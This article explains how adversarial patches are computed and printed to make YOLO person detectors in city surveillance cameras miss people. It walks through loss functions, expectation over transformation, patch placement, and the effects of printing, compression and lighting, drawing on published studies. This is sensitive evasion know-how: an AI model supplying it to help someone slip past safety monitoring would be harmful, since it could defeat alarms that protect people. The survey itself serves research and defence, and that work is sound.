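# Adversarial patches against person detection in city surveillance and traffic cameras

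## How city cameras detect people automatically

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, printed on card or cloth, that someone has computed to make an image-recognition model give a wrong output. A person detector is a model that marks where people are in a picture, and patches against it are meant to make it miss the person carrying the pattern. Police forces, transport operators and traffic departments run such detectors on footage from public cameras because a city may own thousands of cameras, more than people can watch. A person the detector misses is still in the recording and plainly visible to anyone who looks at the screen, but the software may fail at tasks it was meant to do unattended, such as counting that person, following them or raising an alarm.

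### From the lens to the operator

A camera above a station entrance that is closed for the night captures a frame and compresses it so that the network can carry the video. Compression removes fine detail, and it removes more when bandwidth is short. The stream then commonly splits, with one copy going to storage and live monitors and the other to video analytics, the software that interprets camera images automatically. This software may run in the camera, on a small computer nearby or on a central server.

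The analytics software first scales the frame to the input size of its detector. At an input size of 640 pixels, common for current models, a frame 1,920 pixels wide shrinks to a third, and a pedestrian 90 pixels tall shrinks to 30. The person detector then returns a list of bounding boxes, rectangles around the objects it detects, each with a label such as "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A tracker compares this list with those of earlier frames and links the boxes that probably belong to the same person into a path. The system then checks the paths against rules, which might forbid being in a marked area between midnight and 5 a.m., crossing a line towards the tracks, or exceeding a set number of people on a platform. When a rule is broken, the system sends an alert, often a short clip with the box drawn in, and an operator decides whether to dismiss it or send somebody.

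Most of this chain depends on the detector. Ultralytics, the company that publishes several of the best-known detection models, describes tracking as a function that runs on top of detection. It says its ready-made applications, which include object counting, queue management and security alarms, also start from detections. If the detector draws no box around a person, the tracker has nothing to link and the rule for the closed entrance never triggers.

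Only some behaviour analysis depends on person detection. Some systems estimate each person's posture to recognise a fall or a fight. In pose models like those *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes, one network finds the person and the joints together, so if it misses a person, it does not locate their joints either. Other systems learn the usual motion in a scene and flag departures from it, which can be done without drawing a box around anyone.

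Plain recording, live viewing, searching the archive by time and place, and number-plate reading do not depend on the person detector. Simple motion alarms, which react to changing pixels, would also still go off for a person the detector misses. But headlights and windblown leaves set them off too, which is much of the reason operators wanted detectors. Vehicle counting often uses the same model as person detection but a different label, so hiding a pedestrian does not affect it.

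### How a YOLO detector arrives at a box

Many of the detectors in research on patches belong to the YOLO family, named after the paper *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015). Earlier systems proposed regions of the image and then classified them one at a time. R-CNN, for example, took more than 40 seconds per image. YOLO computes all boxes and labels in a single run of one neural network. Its first version processed 45 frames a second on a graphics card of the time, which was fast enough for live video.

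That first version lays a grid of 7 by 7 cells over the picture. The cell that contains the centre of an object is responsible for detecting it. Each cell predicts two candidate boxes, 98 in all, and each candidate consists of four numbers for position and size and a fifth for confidence, which Redmon and colleagues define as

confidence = Pr(Object) × IoU.

IoU, intersection over union, is the area that two rectangles share divided by the area they cover together: 1 if they coincide, 0 if they do not touch. Here it compares the predicted box with the true one, so the network learns to estimate both whether anything is there and how well the box fits. Each cell also predicts the probability of every class on the assumption that it holds an object. Multiplying the two gives the score that decides:

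score for "person" = Pr(person | Object) × confidence.

If a box has a class probability of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.8, its score is their product, 0.72, and software with a threshold of 0.5 keeps the box. If something in the picture lowers the confidence to 0.3, the score falls to 0.27 and the software discards the box, even though the class probability is still 0.9. *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) points out that an attacker can in theory lower either factor. The patch that researchers at KU Leuven presented in 2019 lowered the confidence.

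Most cells in most pictures contain no object, and training pushes their confidence scores towards zero. A successful patch moves the scores for an area containing a person towards those of empty cells. In principle, it can also affect predictions outside the area it covers, because YOLO predicts each box from features of the whole image.

The detector usually produces several candidate boxes for the same person. The standard way to remove the duplicates is non-maximum suppression (NMS). The software keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the others that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the next-highest box that remains. To hide a person, an attack must lower the scores of all the boxes that cover them below the detection threshold. If it lowers only the best box's score, the second-best box is kept instead, as long as its score is still above the threshold.

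YOLOv3 produces 120,960 candidates for a single image of 1,024 by 1,920 pixels, according to *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection* (2019).

### Older and newer versions

The increase comes from finer grids and anchor boxes. An anchor is a typical box shape that the network adjusts instead of predicting a rectangle from scratch. In *YOLOv3*, Redmon and Farhadi (2018) clustered the boxes in their training data to get nine anchors, from 10 by 13 pixels to 373 by 326, and assigned three to each of three grids. For every anchor in every cell, the model outputs 85 numbers: four for the box, 80 class scores, and one objectness score, which rates whether the box contains any object. YOLOv5, from 2020, still uses anchors and trains an objectness score, according to Ultralytics' *YOLOv8 vs YOLOv5*. YOLOv7, from 2022, does too, according to *Network transferability of adversarial patches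 in real-time object detection* (2024).

In 2023, YOLOv8 introduced a redesigned head, the last part of the network, which predicts boxes without anchors and has no objectness branch. MMYOLO's *yolov8 description*, part of the documentation of an open-source detection toolbox, calls this the most significant change. *TACO* (2024), a study of camouflage for trucks, explains that the objectness score was dropped because it had proved redundant. NVIDIA describes the output as three grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells, which make 8,400 candidates, each with four box values and 80 class scores. Without an objectness score, the class score for "person" serves as the confidence score, so an attack written to lower objectness must lower the class score instead.

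Newer YOLO models also handle duplicate detections differently. YOLOv10, from 2024, trains two heads together. The one-to-many head still gives many candidates per object, while the one-to-one head learns to give exactly one and so needs no NMS. YOLO26 has the same two heads, and its one-to-one head returns at most 300 detections per image. Jocher and colleagues call the one-to-one head the default in their June 2026 paper. But according to the current Ultralytics documentation, prediction uses the one-to-many head with NMS unless the user chooses otherwise, because it scores 0.6 to 0.8 points higher on the usual accuracy benchmark. Some hardware formats cannot run the one-to-one head and always use the one-to-many head.

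| Version | Year | Anchor boxes | Separate objectness score | Duplicate removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 2018 | yes | yes | NMS |
| YOLOv5 (original) | 2020 | yes | yes | NMS |
| YOLOv7 | 2022 | yes | yes | NMS |
| YOLOv8 | 2023 | no | no | NMS |
| YOLOv10 | 2024 | no | no | not needed |
| YOLO11 | 2024 | no | no | NMS |
| YOLO26 | 2026 | no | no | NMS by default, optional |

YOLO26, released in January 2026, is the latest Ultralytics version that anyone can install. The company has announced YOLO27 for later in the year but has not given a date or published the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. In *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*, a review last revised in September 2026, Sapkota and Karkee (2025) describe the small YOLO27 models as conventional convolutional networks and the larger ones as using a transformer to produce boxes directly. They call the accuracy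 figures preliminary.

Street cameras do not necessarily run the newest release. Ultralytics recommends the 2024 model, YOLO11, alongside YOLO26 for stable production use, and keeps YOLOv5 available for legacy projects. Version names can also be misleading. Ultralytics' architecture guide, *YOLO 아키텍처 설명*, explains that the original YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 have anchors, but that the company's main software package ships anchor-free variants called YOLOv3u and YOLOv5u. A patch result for "YOLOv5" in a 2021 paper may therefore concern a different output layer from the one in a system that lists "YOLOv5" on its data sheet today. Anyone assessing an installation needs to know exactly which model file, head and threshold it uses.

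The number of city systems that run YOLO is hard to establish. Jocher and colleagues call the YOLO family the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry, but they work for its main publisher and cite no count.

### Counting people found and people missed

Suppose ten test pictures show one person each. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector draws nine boxes labelled "person", eight on people and one on a litter bin. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, 8 of 9, or 89 per cent. Recall is the share of the people present that the detector finds, 8 of 10, or 80 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 might find a ninth person but also add three more false boxes. Recall would rise to 90 per cent and precision would drop to 9 of 13, or 69 per cent.

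Average precision (AP), the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds. It reaches its maximum of 1 when every real person scores higher than every false box. Papers often report mAP, the mean of AP over all object classes.

A box traditionally counts as correct if its IoU with the hand-drawn box is at least 0.5. The benchmark COCO, a large public collection of labelled photographs, averages results over limits from 0.5 to 0.95. Redmon and Farhadi objected to this emphasis on exact boxes, citing a finding that people struggle to tell an IoU of 0.3 from one of 0.5. Their objection has some force for intrusion alarms, because a poorly placed box around a trespasser often triggers the same alert as an accurate one. A patch that only shifts the box can therefore lower the AP reported in a study without affecting the alarm.

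If the same ten people each wear a patch and the detector finds only three of them at a threshold of 0.5, recall falls from 80 to 30 per cent. The attack success rate, the share of test images in which the detector misses the patched person, is 70 per cent. But the detector had already missed two of the ten without patches. If the three it still finds were all among the original eight, the patch accounts for five losses out of eight, or 62.5 per cent. Both figures are defensible, so a success rate means little unless the study states what it counts as a miss and the detector's recall without the patch.

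If the detector still draws a box around the litter bin, precision only falls to 3 of 4, even though the detector now misses most of the people. AP can also understate the effect on an alarm, because it depends on the order of the scores and not on their level. If a patch cuts every person's score from 0.9 to 0.4 and false boxes stay below 0.4, AP does not change, but a system with a threshold of 0.5 reports nobody.

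### What counts as a patch

*Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019) describes a patch with a mask. In the usual notation, with x for the picture, z for the pattern and m for a mask that is 1 where the patch lies and 0 everywhere else, the altered picture is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ z,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Inside the mask the pattern replaces the picture completely and may take any colour that a pixel can have. Outside it nothing changes.

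The better-known adversarial examples add a small amount to every pixel, x′ = x + δ, with δ kept so small that a viewer does not notice the change. To make this change, an attacker needs access to the image data after the camera has taken the picture. A patch is easy to see, but a person can carry it through the scene.

An adversarial patch also differs from simply covering oneself. A detector misses a person behind a large umbrella because little of them is visible. A patch typically covers only part of the torso, leaving the head and legs in view, and is supposed to work through its particular arrangement of colours. To separate the two effects, researchers can have the same people carry a plain or randomly coloured sheet of the same size. If the detector misses them as often with this sheet as with the patch, the computed pattern has no additional effect.

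Attacks on face recognition target a different step from attacks on person detection. A person detector only establishes that somebody is there, while a face recogniser compares a face with stored ones to identify the person. If someone wears patterned glasses that disrupt face recognition, the detector still draws a box labelled "person" around them. A system that searches for faces separately may also find the face of someone the detector misses.

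### What the attacker knows and controls

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model, including its weights, and can calculate how each pixel of the pattern changes the model's score. The makers of YOLO models publish pretrained weights that anyone can download, so if a city uses those weights unchanged, attackers can get an exact copy of its model. If a supplier retrains the model on its own footage, the public version is no longer an exact copy, although the two may still have much in common.

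In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals. In some studies, the attacker can query the model repeatedly by submitting pictures and reading the boxes or scores it returns. A passer-by cannot query a police system this way and sees at most whether somebody reacts. They therefore have to rely on transfer, which means computing the patch on a model they do have and hoping that it also works on the one behind the camera.

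The attacker controls only what they wear or carry and, within limits, how they move. They do not control the camera's height and lens, the light, the compression, the scaling, the detection threshold or the video stream. Someone who could alter the stream would not need a patch, because they could remove the person from the picture. Many published figures nevertheless come from digital tests, in which researchers paste the pattern into image files and pass these to the detector. These tests give the patch an advantage it would not have on the street, because they keep its colours exact and leave out the effects of lens, fabric and weather.

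## How a pattern is computed to hide a person

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), at KU Leuven in Belgium, published the first method for hiding people from a detector with a printed pattern. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* describes a pattern about 40 centimetres square that a person holds in front of the body. It was computed to fool YOLOv2, a popular detector at the time. Earlier attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all have the same shape and nearly the same red, so an attacker can fit a sticker to a known surface. People differ in clothing, size and pose, and they may face the camera or turn away. The pattern therefore had to work on people who did not appear in the pictures used to compute it.

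### The patch as the unknown

Training a detector means showing it labelled pictures and adjusting the network's weights until its output matches the labels. The KU Leuven method uses the same technique but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts only the colour values of the patch.

The detector first marks the people in a collection of photographs. A program then pastes the current version of the patch, which starts out as random colours, at the same position in each of these boxes. Before pasting, it turns and resizes the patch a little, varies its brightness and contrast and adds noise, to imitate what a camera might record. The detector processes the altered pictures, and from its output the program calculates the loss, a single number that is high as long as the detector still reports people. The last step is to compute the gradient, which states for every pixel of the patch how the loss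 would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The program moves each pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and starts again. In its simplest form, with P for the patch and η for the size of the step, the update is

P ← P − η · ∂L/∂P.

Because the photographs show many different people, the resulting patch works on average across people rather than for one person in particular. Computing the gradient requires the detector's weights, so this is a white-box attack.

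The loss has three terms:

L = α · L_nps + β · L_tv + L_obj.

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the picture, and lowering it hides the person. The other two terms keep the pattern within what a printer and a camera can reproduce. The factors α and β weight those terms, and Thys and colleagues chose their values by trial.

The non-printability score, L_nps, compares each pixel p of the patch with a set C of colours that a common printer can produce, and adds up the distances to the nearest one:

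L_nps = Σ_p min_{c ∈ C} |p − c|.

A pixel whose colour is in the set of printable colours adds nothing to the printability term of the loss. Without this term, the optimisation could settle on colours that a screen can show but a printer cannot reproduce.

The total variation, L_tv, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

L_tv = Σ_{i,j} √( (p_{i,j} − p_{i+1,j})² + (p_{i,j} − p_{i,j+1})² ).

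If a pixel and both its neighbours have the value 0.5, the pixel adds 0 to the patch's total variation. If the neighbours instead have the values 0.9 and 0.2, the differences are 0.4 and 0.3, and the pixel adds 0.5. A patch of fine random speckle therefore has a higher total variation than a patch of smooth colour areas. Speckle can be effective in an image file, but a lens or video compression removes it before coarser detail.

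### Why every candidate box counts

A patch hides a person only if it lowers the score of every candidate box on that person below the detection threshold. Suppose a detector produces three boxes on one person, with scores of 0.82, 0.74 and 0.55, and the threshold is 0.4. Without a patch, non-maximum suppression keeps the 0.82 box and deletes the other two as duplicates. If a patch lowers only the best box, to 0.30, the software discards that box but still detects the person, because the 0.74 box is no longer a duplicate of a higher-scoring one. If the patch also lowers the second box to 0.35, the software still detects the person from the 0.55 box.

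L_obj takes the maximum objectness score in the picture, so the optimization lowers the boxes' scores one after another. Once the first box has dropped below 0.74, the second has the highest score, and the next steps lower that one. When the maximum is below 0.4, every box's objectness is below 0.4, and so is every final score, because multiplying objectness by a class probability never raises it.

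Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, put all the candidates into the loss at once. They point out that a detector usually produces hundreds or thousands of candidates that overlap one object, which makes it much harder to fool than a classifier with a single output. Their loss is

L_obj(P) = E_{θ,I} Σ_i max{ S_i(R_θ(I, P)) + 1, 0 }².

Here R_θ(I, P) is the picture I with the patch pasted onto each person under a random change θ of lighting, angle and size. S_i is the raw score of candidate i, and E is the average over pictures and changes. Raw scores are positive where the detector finds something and negative where it does not. The usual conversion into probabilities turns a raw score of 0 into 0.5 and −1 into about 0.27.

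The three boxes above have raw scores of 1.52, 1.05 and 0.20, which add 6.3, 4.2 and 1.4 to the sum. Pushing only the highest-scoring box below −1 removes 6.3 and leaves 5.6, so the optimisation continues with the others. A box below −1 adds nothing, so that the optimisation does not use the patch's limited pixels on boxes the software would discard anyway.

Wu and colleagues kept a small total-variation term, but for another reason. Scaling the patch down to fit a person skips certain pixels almost every time, and without the term, optimisation would barely change their random starting colours.

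### What the 2019 test measured

Thys and colleagues computed one patch to lower YOLOv2's objectness score, one to lower its class score and one to lower the product of the two. They pasted the patches into test photographs of pedestrians, with the same random changes as before, and set the detection threshold at 0.4, which balanced precision and recall on pictures without patches.

| Patch | Recall | Difference from random noise |
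|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | |
| Random noise | 87.14% | |
| Class score minimised | 77.58% | −9.56 points |
| Product of both scores minimised | 39.31% | −47.83 points |
| Objectness score minimised | 26.46% | −60.68 points |

The percentages count only people whom YOLOv2 had detected in the same photographs without patches, which is why the first row shows 100 per cent. With the best patch, the detector still found 26.46 per cent of those people. If it had originally found 80 per cent of everyone present, its true recall with that patch would be about 21 per cent.

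The noise row shows how much a patch hides a person just by covering part of the body. Random colours alone lowered detection by almost 13 points. The patch that minimised the class score lowered it only a little more, while the objectness patch lowered it by 61 points more than random colours did.

This gap probably comes from how objectness and the class probabilities are trained, since the two factors play the same part in the product. Training gives objectness a target value for empty background, and the patch can push objectness towards it. The class probabilities have no such target, because YOLO's training adjusts them only where there is an object, as *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* explains. In a YOLOv2 box they always add up to 1, so the probability of "person" can fall only if that of another class rises.

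When Thys and colleagues minimised the product of both scores, one patch came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as another class. Teddy bears are one of the 80 classes in the COCO photographs used to train YOLOv2. A box labelled "teddy bear" would not trigger a rule about people, so the attack may still succeed. But such a patch is less likely to work on a detector trained without that class, a problem the objectness patch did not have.

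The group also filmed people holding a printed patch. The paper reports that the patch seemed to work quite well and that its position on the body mattered, but it gives no success rate. The figures in the table all come from digital tests, so they do not account for the effectiveness a patch loses when printed.

### Why a pattern on the torso can hide the whole body

A human observer can still recognize someone holding such a patch because their head, arms and legs remain visible. YOLO combines the head, the legs and the patch into one score for each box on the person, rather than scoring body parts separately and adding them up. It can do this because each output's receptive field, the part of the image that affects it, can span the whole image. If the patch lowers the "object" score enough, YOLO misses the person even though their legs are visible.

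Placing the patch near the centre of the body probably helps, because the grid cell responsible for a standing person is somewhere on the trunk. In the KU Leuven test, most of the people who were still detected had an off-centre patch. Thys and colleagues attribute this to the optimisation, which always placed the patch in the middle of the bounding box, but their test cannot separate that effect from the effect of the grid cell's location.

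Wu and colleagues mapped YOLOv2's objectness scores across several pictures, with and without a patch. When the patch was on a person, the scores for that area dropped, even though the patch left the face, hands and legs uncovered.

Covering people with any of the tested patches made YOLOv2 worse at detecting them, but the computed pattern had a much larger effect than the others. Average precision for people was 63.6 per cent without a patch, 52.0 with random colours, 48.0 with a plain grey sheet and 10.7 with the computed pattern. Another control was a piece of Georges Seurat's painting *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte*, which looks much like the computed patch, with small figures and umbrellas. Average precision with the Seurat was 43.4 per cent, close to the result for the grey sheet, so the computed patch's effect does not come from what a human viewer would recognise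 in it.

Patches computed on other kinds of objects can also hide people. Wu and colleagues computed one patch on pictures of horses and another on pictures of buses, then pasted them onto people. Average precision for "person" fell from 83.3 to 16.0 with either patch, compared with 35.8 for a grey sheet and 5.5 for a patch computed on people. Much of a patch's effect seems to come from suppressing the detector's response to objects in general.

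A patch could in principle also succeed by shifting or distorting the box so that it no longer counts as a match. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a study of roadside cameras, varied the overlap a box needs to count as a detection. The attack success rate on YOLOv2 was 89.71 per cent at both 0.1 and 0.5. If the boxes had only shifted, more of them would have counted at 0.1 and the success rate would have been lower there, so most must have vanished or dropped below the confidence threshold. The pattern covers about 85 per cent of the body in rendered scenes, so this result is weaker evidence for a sheet held in front of the chest.

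### Patches elsewhere in the scene

A patch need not touch the person if the detector's output draws on the whole picture. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* tested this with a square in the top-left corner that covered less than 6 per cent of the image and overlapped none of the objects under attack. Patches computed separately for each picture lowered YOLOv2's mean average precision from 76.04 to 55.42 per cent. A single patch per object class, tested on pictures not used to compute it, lowered precision from 76.85 to 56.24 per cent. A white square or random noise in the same corner had no effect.

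Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, went further and tried to suppress every object in view from any position in the picture. They did not write a loss for this purpose. They took the one used to train the detector and maximised it:

max_δ E_{x,y,t} [ J( h(A(δ, x, t)), y ) ].

The function A pastes the patch δ into the picture x under a random transformation t. The detector is h, the list of true boxes is y, and J measures how far the detector's output is from y. Every grid cell that overlaps a true box adds to J, and J rises most when the detector reports none of the true boxes. DPatch, a 2018 method, instead treated the patch as the only correct detection. Lee and Kolter suspect that this concentrates the loss on the one cell containing the patch, so that the loss stays low even when the detector reports all the real objects along with the patch.

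The results depend on the threshold and on whether the patch uses only colours that a real image can contain. With permissible colours, the patch lowered YOLOv3's mean average precision from 55.4 to 13.8 per cent at a threshold of 0.001, and from 40.9 to 7.2 per cent at 0.5, the default for live detection. The paper's conclusion reports a drop from 55.4 to a single digit, but for a patch with permissible colours, the first figure comes from the 0.001 threshold and the second from 0.5. DPatch, limited to the same colours, lowered precision only to 39.6 per cent at the 0.001 threshold.

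It is unclear from these figures how many people the detector missed, because the patch attracted most of the candidate boxes, and false boxes, like missed objects, lower average precision. *Role of Spatial Context* had excluded false boxes at the patch for that reason. In Lee and Kolter's test, "person" was the most resistant class at a threshold of 0.5, with an average precision of 23.06 per cent under attack.

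A patch placed in the scene could in principle hide everyone in the frame, not just a wearer, but it has to work at a distance from its targets. In front of a webcam, Lee and Kolter's printed patch suppressed detections of moving objects as long as the patch kept still. It had less effect on objects farther away and failed against detections with high enough confidence. A camera over a public square sees people at many distances at once, and the webcam test did not establish that one pattern could hide them all. A worn patch moves with its target and stays near the centre of the bounding box, but it bends with the body and can turn away from the camera.

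### Texture or local shape

The receptive field explains how a patch can affect the outputs for a whole person, but not which properties of the pattern lower the score. One much-cited answer is that networks recognise things by texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed people and image classifiers pictures with contradictory cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. The classifiers were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small learned filters and also form the basis of most YOLO models. Among answers that matched one of the two cues, 95.9 per cent of people's answers matched the shape, while 77.9 per cent of those from ResNet-50, a standard classifier, matched the texture.

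If detectors work in the same way, a patch doesn't need to contain a recognisable image. A strong texture on the chest could outweigh the outline of the body, as the elephant skin outweighed the shape of the cat.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the experiment and its conclusion. They argue that the supposed texture in the mixed pictures also contained colours and pieces of contour, and that it filled the background as well as the object, so the network received far more of it than of shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

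Their own test removes one kind of information at a time and measures how much accuracy is left. ResNet-50 retained 80 per cent of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture but kept the edges. It retained 83 per cent when they cut the pictures into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up the overall outline. Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid also destroys the contours of individual parts, and the network then retained only 28 per cent, while people retained 76 per cent. On this account, a patch works by interrupting short contours, such as the line of an arm against a jacket, or by adding contours that do not belong to a person.

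Both groups found that training affects which cues a network uses. In tests by Geirhos and colleagues, the share of decisions that ResNet-50 based on shape rose from 22 to 81 per cent after training on images with randomly exchanged textures. In tests by Burgert and colleagues, a modern training recipe raised the accuracy that the same network retained without local shape from 28 to 62 per cent. A street camera's detector may therefore rely on different cues from those the 2018 classifiers used.

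The newer experiment is better designed because it does not pit cues of different strengths against each other. Burgert and colleagues concede, though, that no filter removes exactly one kind of cue, and that the artificial edges of shuffled squares may themselves disturb the network. Both studies mainly tested classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture, and neither tested a patch on a person. Huang and colleagues apply the local-shape view to patches and argue that effective ones break up the continuous contours that detectors rely on. This interpretation is plausible, but they adopted it from the classifier results and did not test it against the texture view.

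*Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches* (2024) states that there is no straightforward explanation of why a computed pattern looks as it does, and no method for showing a human reader why it works. *Eigenpatches* (2023) analysed 375 patches and extracted their principal components, a set of basic images that can be combined in a weighted sum to approximate each patch. New combinations of these images also fooled YOLOv7. Patches that work therefore form a large family of related patterns, and a defence that memorises a few known patches does not cover the rest.

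### What later methods changed

The 2019 results concern detectors that have since been replaced, but the loss has changed little. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) still add up three terms, one for the detector's score, one for smoothness and one against impermissible colours. The main difference is in the first term, because YOLOv10 has no objectness score. They instead minimise the confidence for "person" in both its one-to-many and its one-to-one head. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) likewise uses the highest class scores of both heads. An attacker who does not know which head a system uses would risk failure by lowering the scores of only one.

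The poor result of the class-score patch in 2019 does not show that these newer models resist such patches. In YOLOv2, the class score indicated only what kind of object a box contained, whereas in YOLOv8 and its successors it also has to be low where there is no object. A patch can therefore push the score towards the value for empty background.

Grey sheets lowered YOLOv10's average precision for people from 0.59 to 0.52 on a scale up to 1. Bayer and colleagues measured a further loss of at most 0.16 in the simplest of their four series, which tested successive patches against the normal detector and versions trained to resist them. Each person had only a one-in-two chance of getting a patch, so many people in the test pictures had none. The researchers also averaged precision over strict overlap limits. This seemingly modest loss therefore cannot be compared with the 26.46 per cent recall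 from 2019, and it does not show that newer detectors are safer.

Since 2021, some researchers have searched among the images that a generative network can produce instead of optimising the pixels directly. The resulting patches look more like ordinary clothing prints. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* builds the pattern from cells, each containing the points closest to one centre, and omits the smoothness and colour terms. Some researchers compute a pattern on several detectors at once, hoping it will also work against other detectors. Other methods query the target model repeatedly instead of using gradients.

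The simulation of the person has changed the most. The KU Leuven program pasted a flat square into a photograph. Newer methods put the pattern on a three-dimensional model of a clothed body and render it with folds, shadows and changing poses. Huang and colleagues render whole sequences of movement and add a penalty to the loss when the detector finds a person again after a run of missed frames. The penalty grows with the length of the run, which steers the optimisation towards patterns that hide someone continuously rather than only in scattered frames.

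## What print, cloth, distance and light do to a patch

Ink, cloth, the lens and the camera's electronics each alter a patch's pattern before it reaches the detector. When researchers have tested the same pattern both in image files and in front of a camera, it has usually been weaker in front of the camera. The loss has ranged from a few percentage points to the pattern's entire effect.

### From ink to the detector's input

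Printing dulls a patch's colours. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) took a photograph in normal daylight of a patch printed on ordinary paper. Its colours were less saturated and its edges less sharp than in the original file. The non-printability score in the KU Leuven loss does not predict how printed colours will look on a particular fabric or in a particular camera. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) instead printed a colour palette on a shirt, photographed it, and fitted a formula that predicts how each digital colour will look once printed and photographed.

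The camera also changes how the patch looks. Its sensor adds noise, and its image signal processor (ISP) turns the raw signal into a picture through a chain of corrections. *ISPCloak* (2026), a paper on attacks against deepfake detectors, describes this chain as highly non-linear, so a colour twice as bright on the shirt may not be twice as bright in the picture. The steps in a hardware ISP are proprietary and users do not know how they behave, according to *All You Need is RAW* (2021). Anyone simulating a city's cameras therefore has to approximate them, which some recent methods do by including a simulated ISP in the optimisation.

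The success of an attack can depend heavily on the camera's image signal processor (ISP). *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) describes attacks that fooled an image classifier behind one camera's ISP or lens but left the same classifier unaffected behind other cameras. More than 90 per cent of the attacks succeeded on the chosen camera. These attacks were designed to be selective, so the result does not show how much an ordinary patch's effect varies from camera to camera. But two cities that run the same detector on different cameras cannot assume that they are equally exposed.

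In a digital test in *DePatch* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), JPEG compression raised the detector's average precision for people with a patch from 17.75 to 27.16 per cent, so the patch lost some of its effect but kept most. Video compression on a busy network may remove considerably more detail than JPEG did in this test.

Scaling also removes detail. The pedestrian who is 90 pixels tall in the camera's frame is only 30 pixels tall at the detector's input. If this person is 1.75 metres tall, a patch 40 centimetres wide is about 21 pixels wide in the frame and 7 at the input, so the detector receives the whole pattern as roughly 50 pixels. Two neighbouring spots with brightness 0.9 and 0.1 that fall into the same pixel average to 0.5, a plain grey.

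Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, tried to limit this loss by building the pattern from connected areas of uniform colour and letting the optimisation change both their colours and their borders. In tests on image files, their best patch lowered YOLOv2's average precision for people from 100 to 16.28 per cent. A patch computed with the KU Leuven method lowered it to 24.97 per cent, and random colours to 92.23 per cent. Patches with too few areas had little effect, so the pattern needs some detail, which a distant camera may not resolve.

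### Averaging over possible views

The KU Leuven program already turned, resized and dimmed the patch at random before each step. Researchers call the general method expectation over transformation (EOT). Instead of lowering the detector's score for one ideal picture, the optimisation lowers the average score over many altered ones:

min_δ E_{t∼T} [ f( t(x, δ) ) ].

Here δ is the pattern, x is the picture, t is a transformation drawn at random from a set T, and f is the score the attack is meant to lower.

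Suppose one pattern lowers a person's score to 0.10 from the front but only to 0.80 from the side, while a second lowers it to 0.35 from the front and 0.45 from the side. The first pattern does better in a test with only frontal pictures. EOT would select the second because its average score over both views is 0.40, compared with 0.45 for the first. The second pattern also keeps the score below a threshold of 0.5 in both views.

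This robustness makes the attack weaker. In *DAP*, Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023) searched for patches among the images a generative network can produce. Without simulated disturbances, the detector's mean average precision fell to 13.21 per cent. When the search also had to allow for noise, rotation and creases, it fell only to 21.53 per cent. An average can also hide a view in which the pattern fails completely. EOT prepares a pattern only for the changes in T, so its value depends on how closely those simulated changes resemble real ones.

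### The Graz experiment

Schack and colleagues, at Graz University of Technology, tested this resemblance in a controlled room. Their static scene contained a bottle, a cup, a potted plant in a vase, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person, but no living person. They tested one printed patch on YOLOv3 and another on YOLOv5. The first was a scene-wide patch made with Lee and Kolter's method, and the second had to overlap the object it was hiding. A lamp with adjustable colour and brightness lit the scene, and a 720p webcam filmed it. They repeated the brightness and colour experiments with a second camera, then tried to reproduce each change in image files.

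The scene-wide patch still worked when tilted about 40 degrees, sideways or up and down. It lost its effect when rotated more than about 20 degrees in the image plane, like the hand of a clock, even though its optimisation had included random rotations. In the digital test, the patch was stronger but showed the same pattern of tolerance to tilt and rotation.

Schack and colleagues tested the scene-wide patch in a room with the camera's exposure time fixed. When they turned up the lamp until bright parts of the picture reached the maximum pixel value and lost detail, the patch stopped working, and YOLOv3 performed as well as it did without a patch. Brightening the image file did not have this effect. The patch failed because the picture was overexposed, which automatic exposure normally counteracts, so it would not necessarily fail on every bright day.

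The overlapping patch mostly worked better in brighter light. YOLOv5's confidence in the picture of the person fell from about 0.63 at 4 lux (a very dim room) to 0.16 at 15 lux and 0.01 at 61 lux. For the tennis racket, the patch worked less well as the light got brighter. Schack and colleagues suspect that the overlapping patch had fewer glaring spots, but they call for further tests.

Coloured light produced the widest gap between the real and digital results. In one example, YOLOv3's mean average precision with the scene-wide patch was 0.40 in the room and 0.14 in the digital imitation, so the imitation made the patch look much stronger than it was. For the imitation, a small neural network estimated the brightness, contrast, hue and saturation that would best match the real picture. Schack and colleagues had only 28 images for training and testing this network, so some of the gap may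 come from a poor match. They also argue that a lamp affects different materials differently, which a uniform colour change to the whole picture cannot reproduce.

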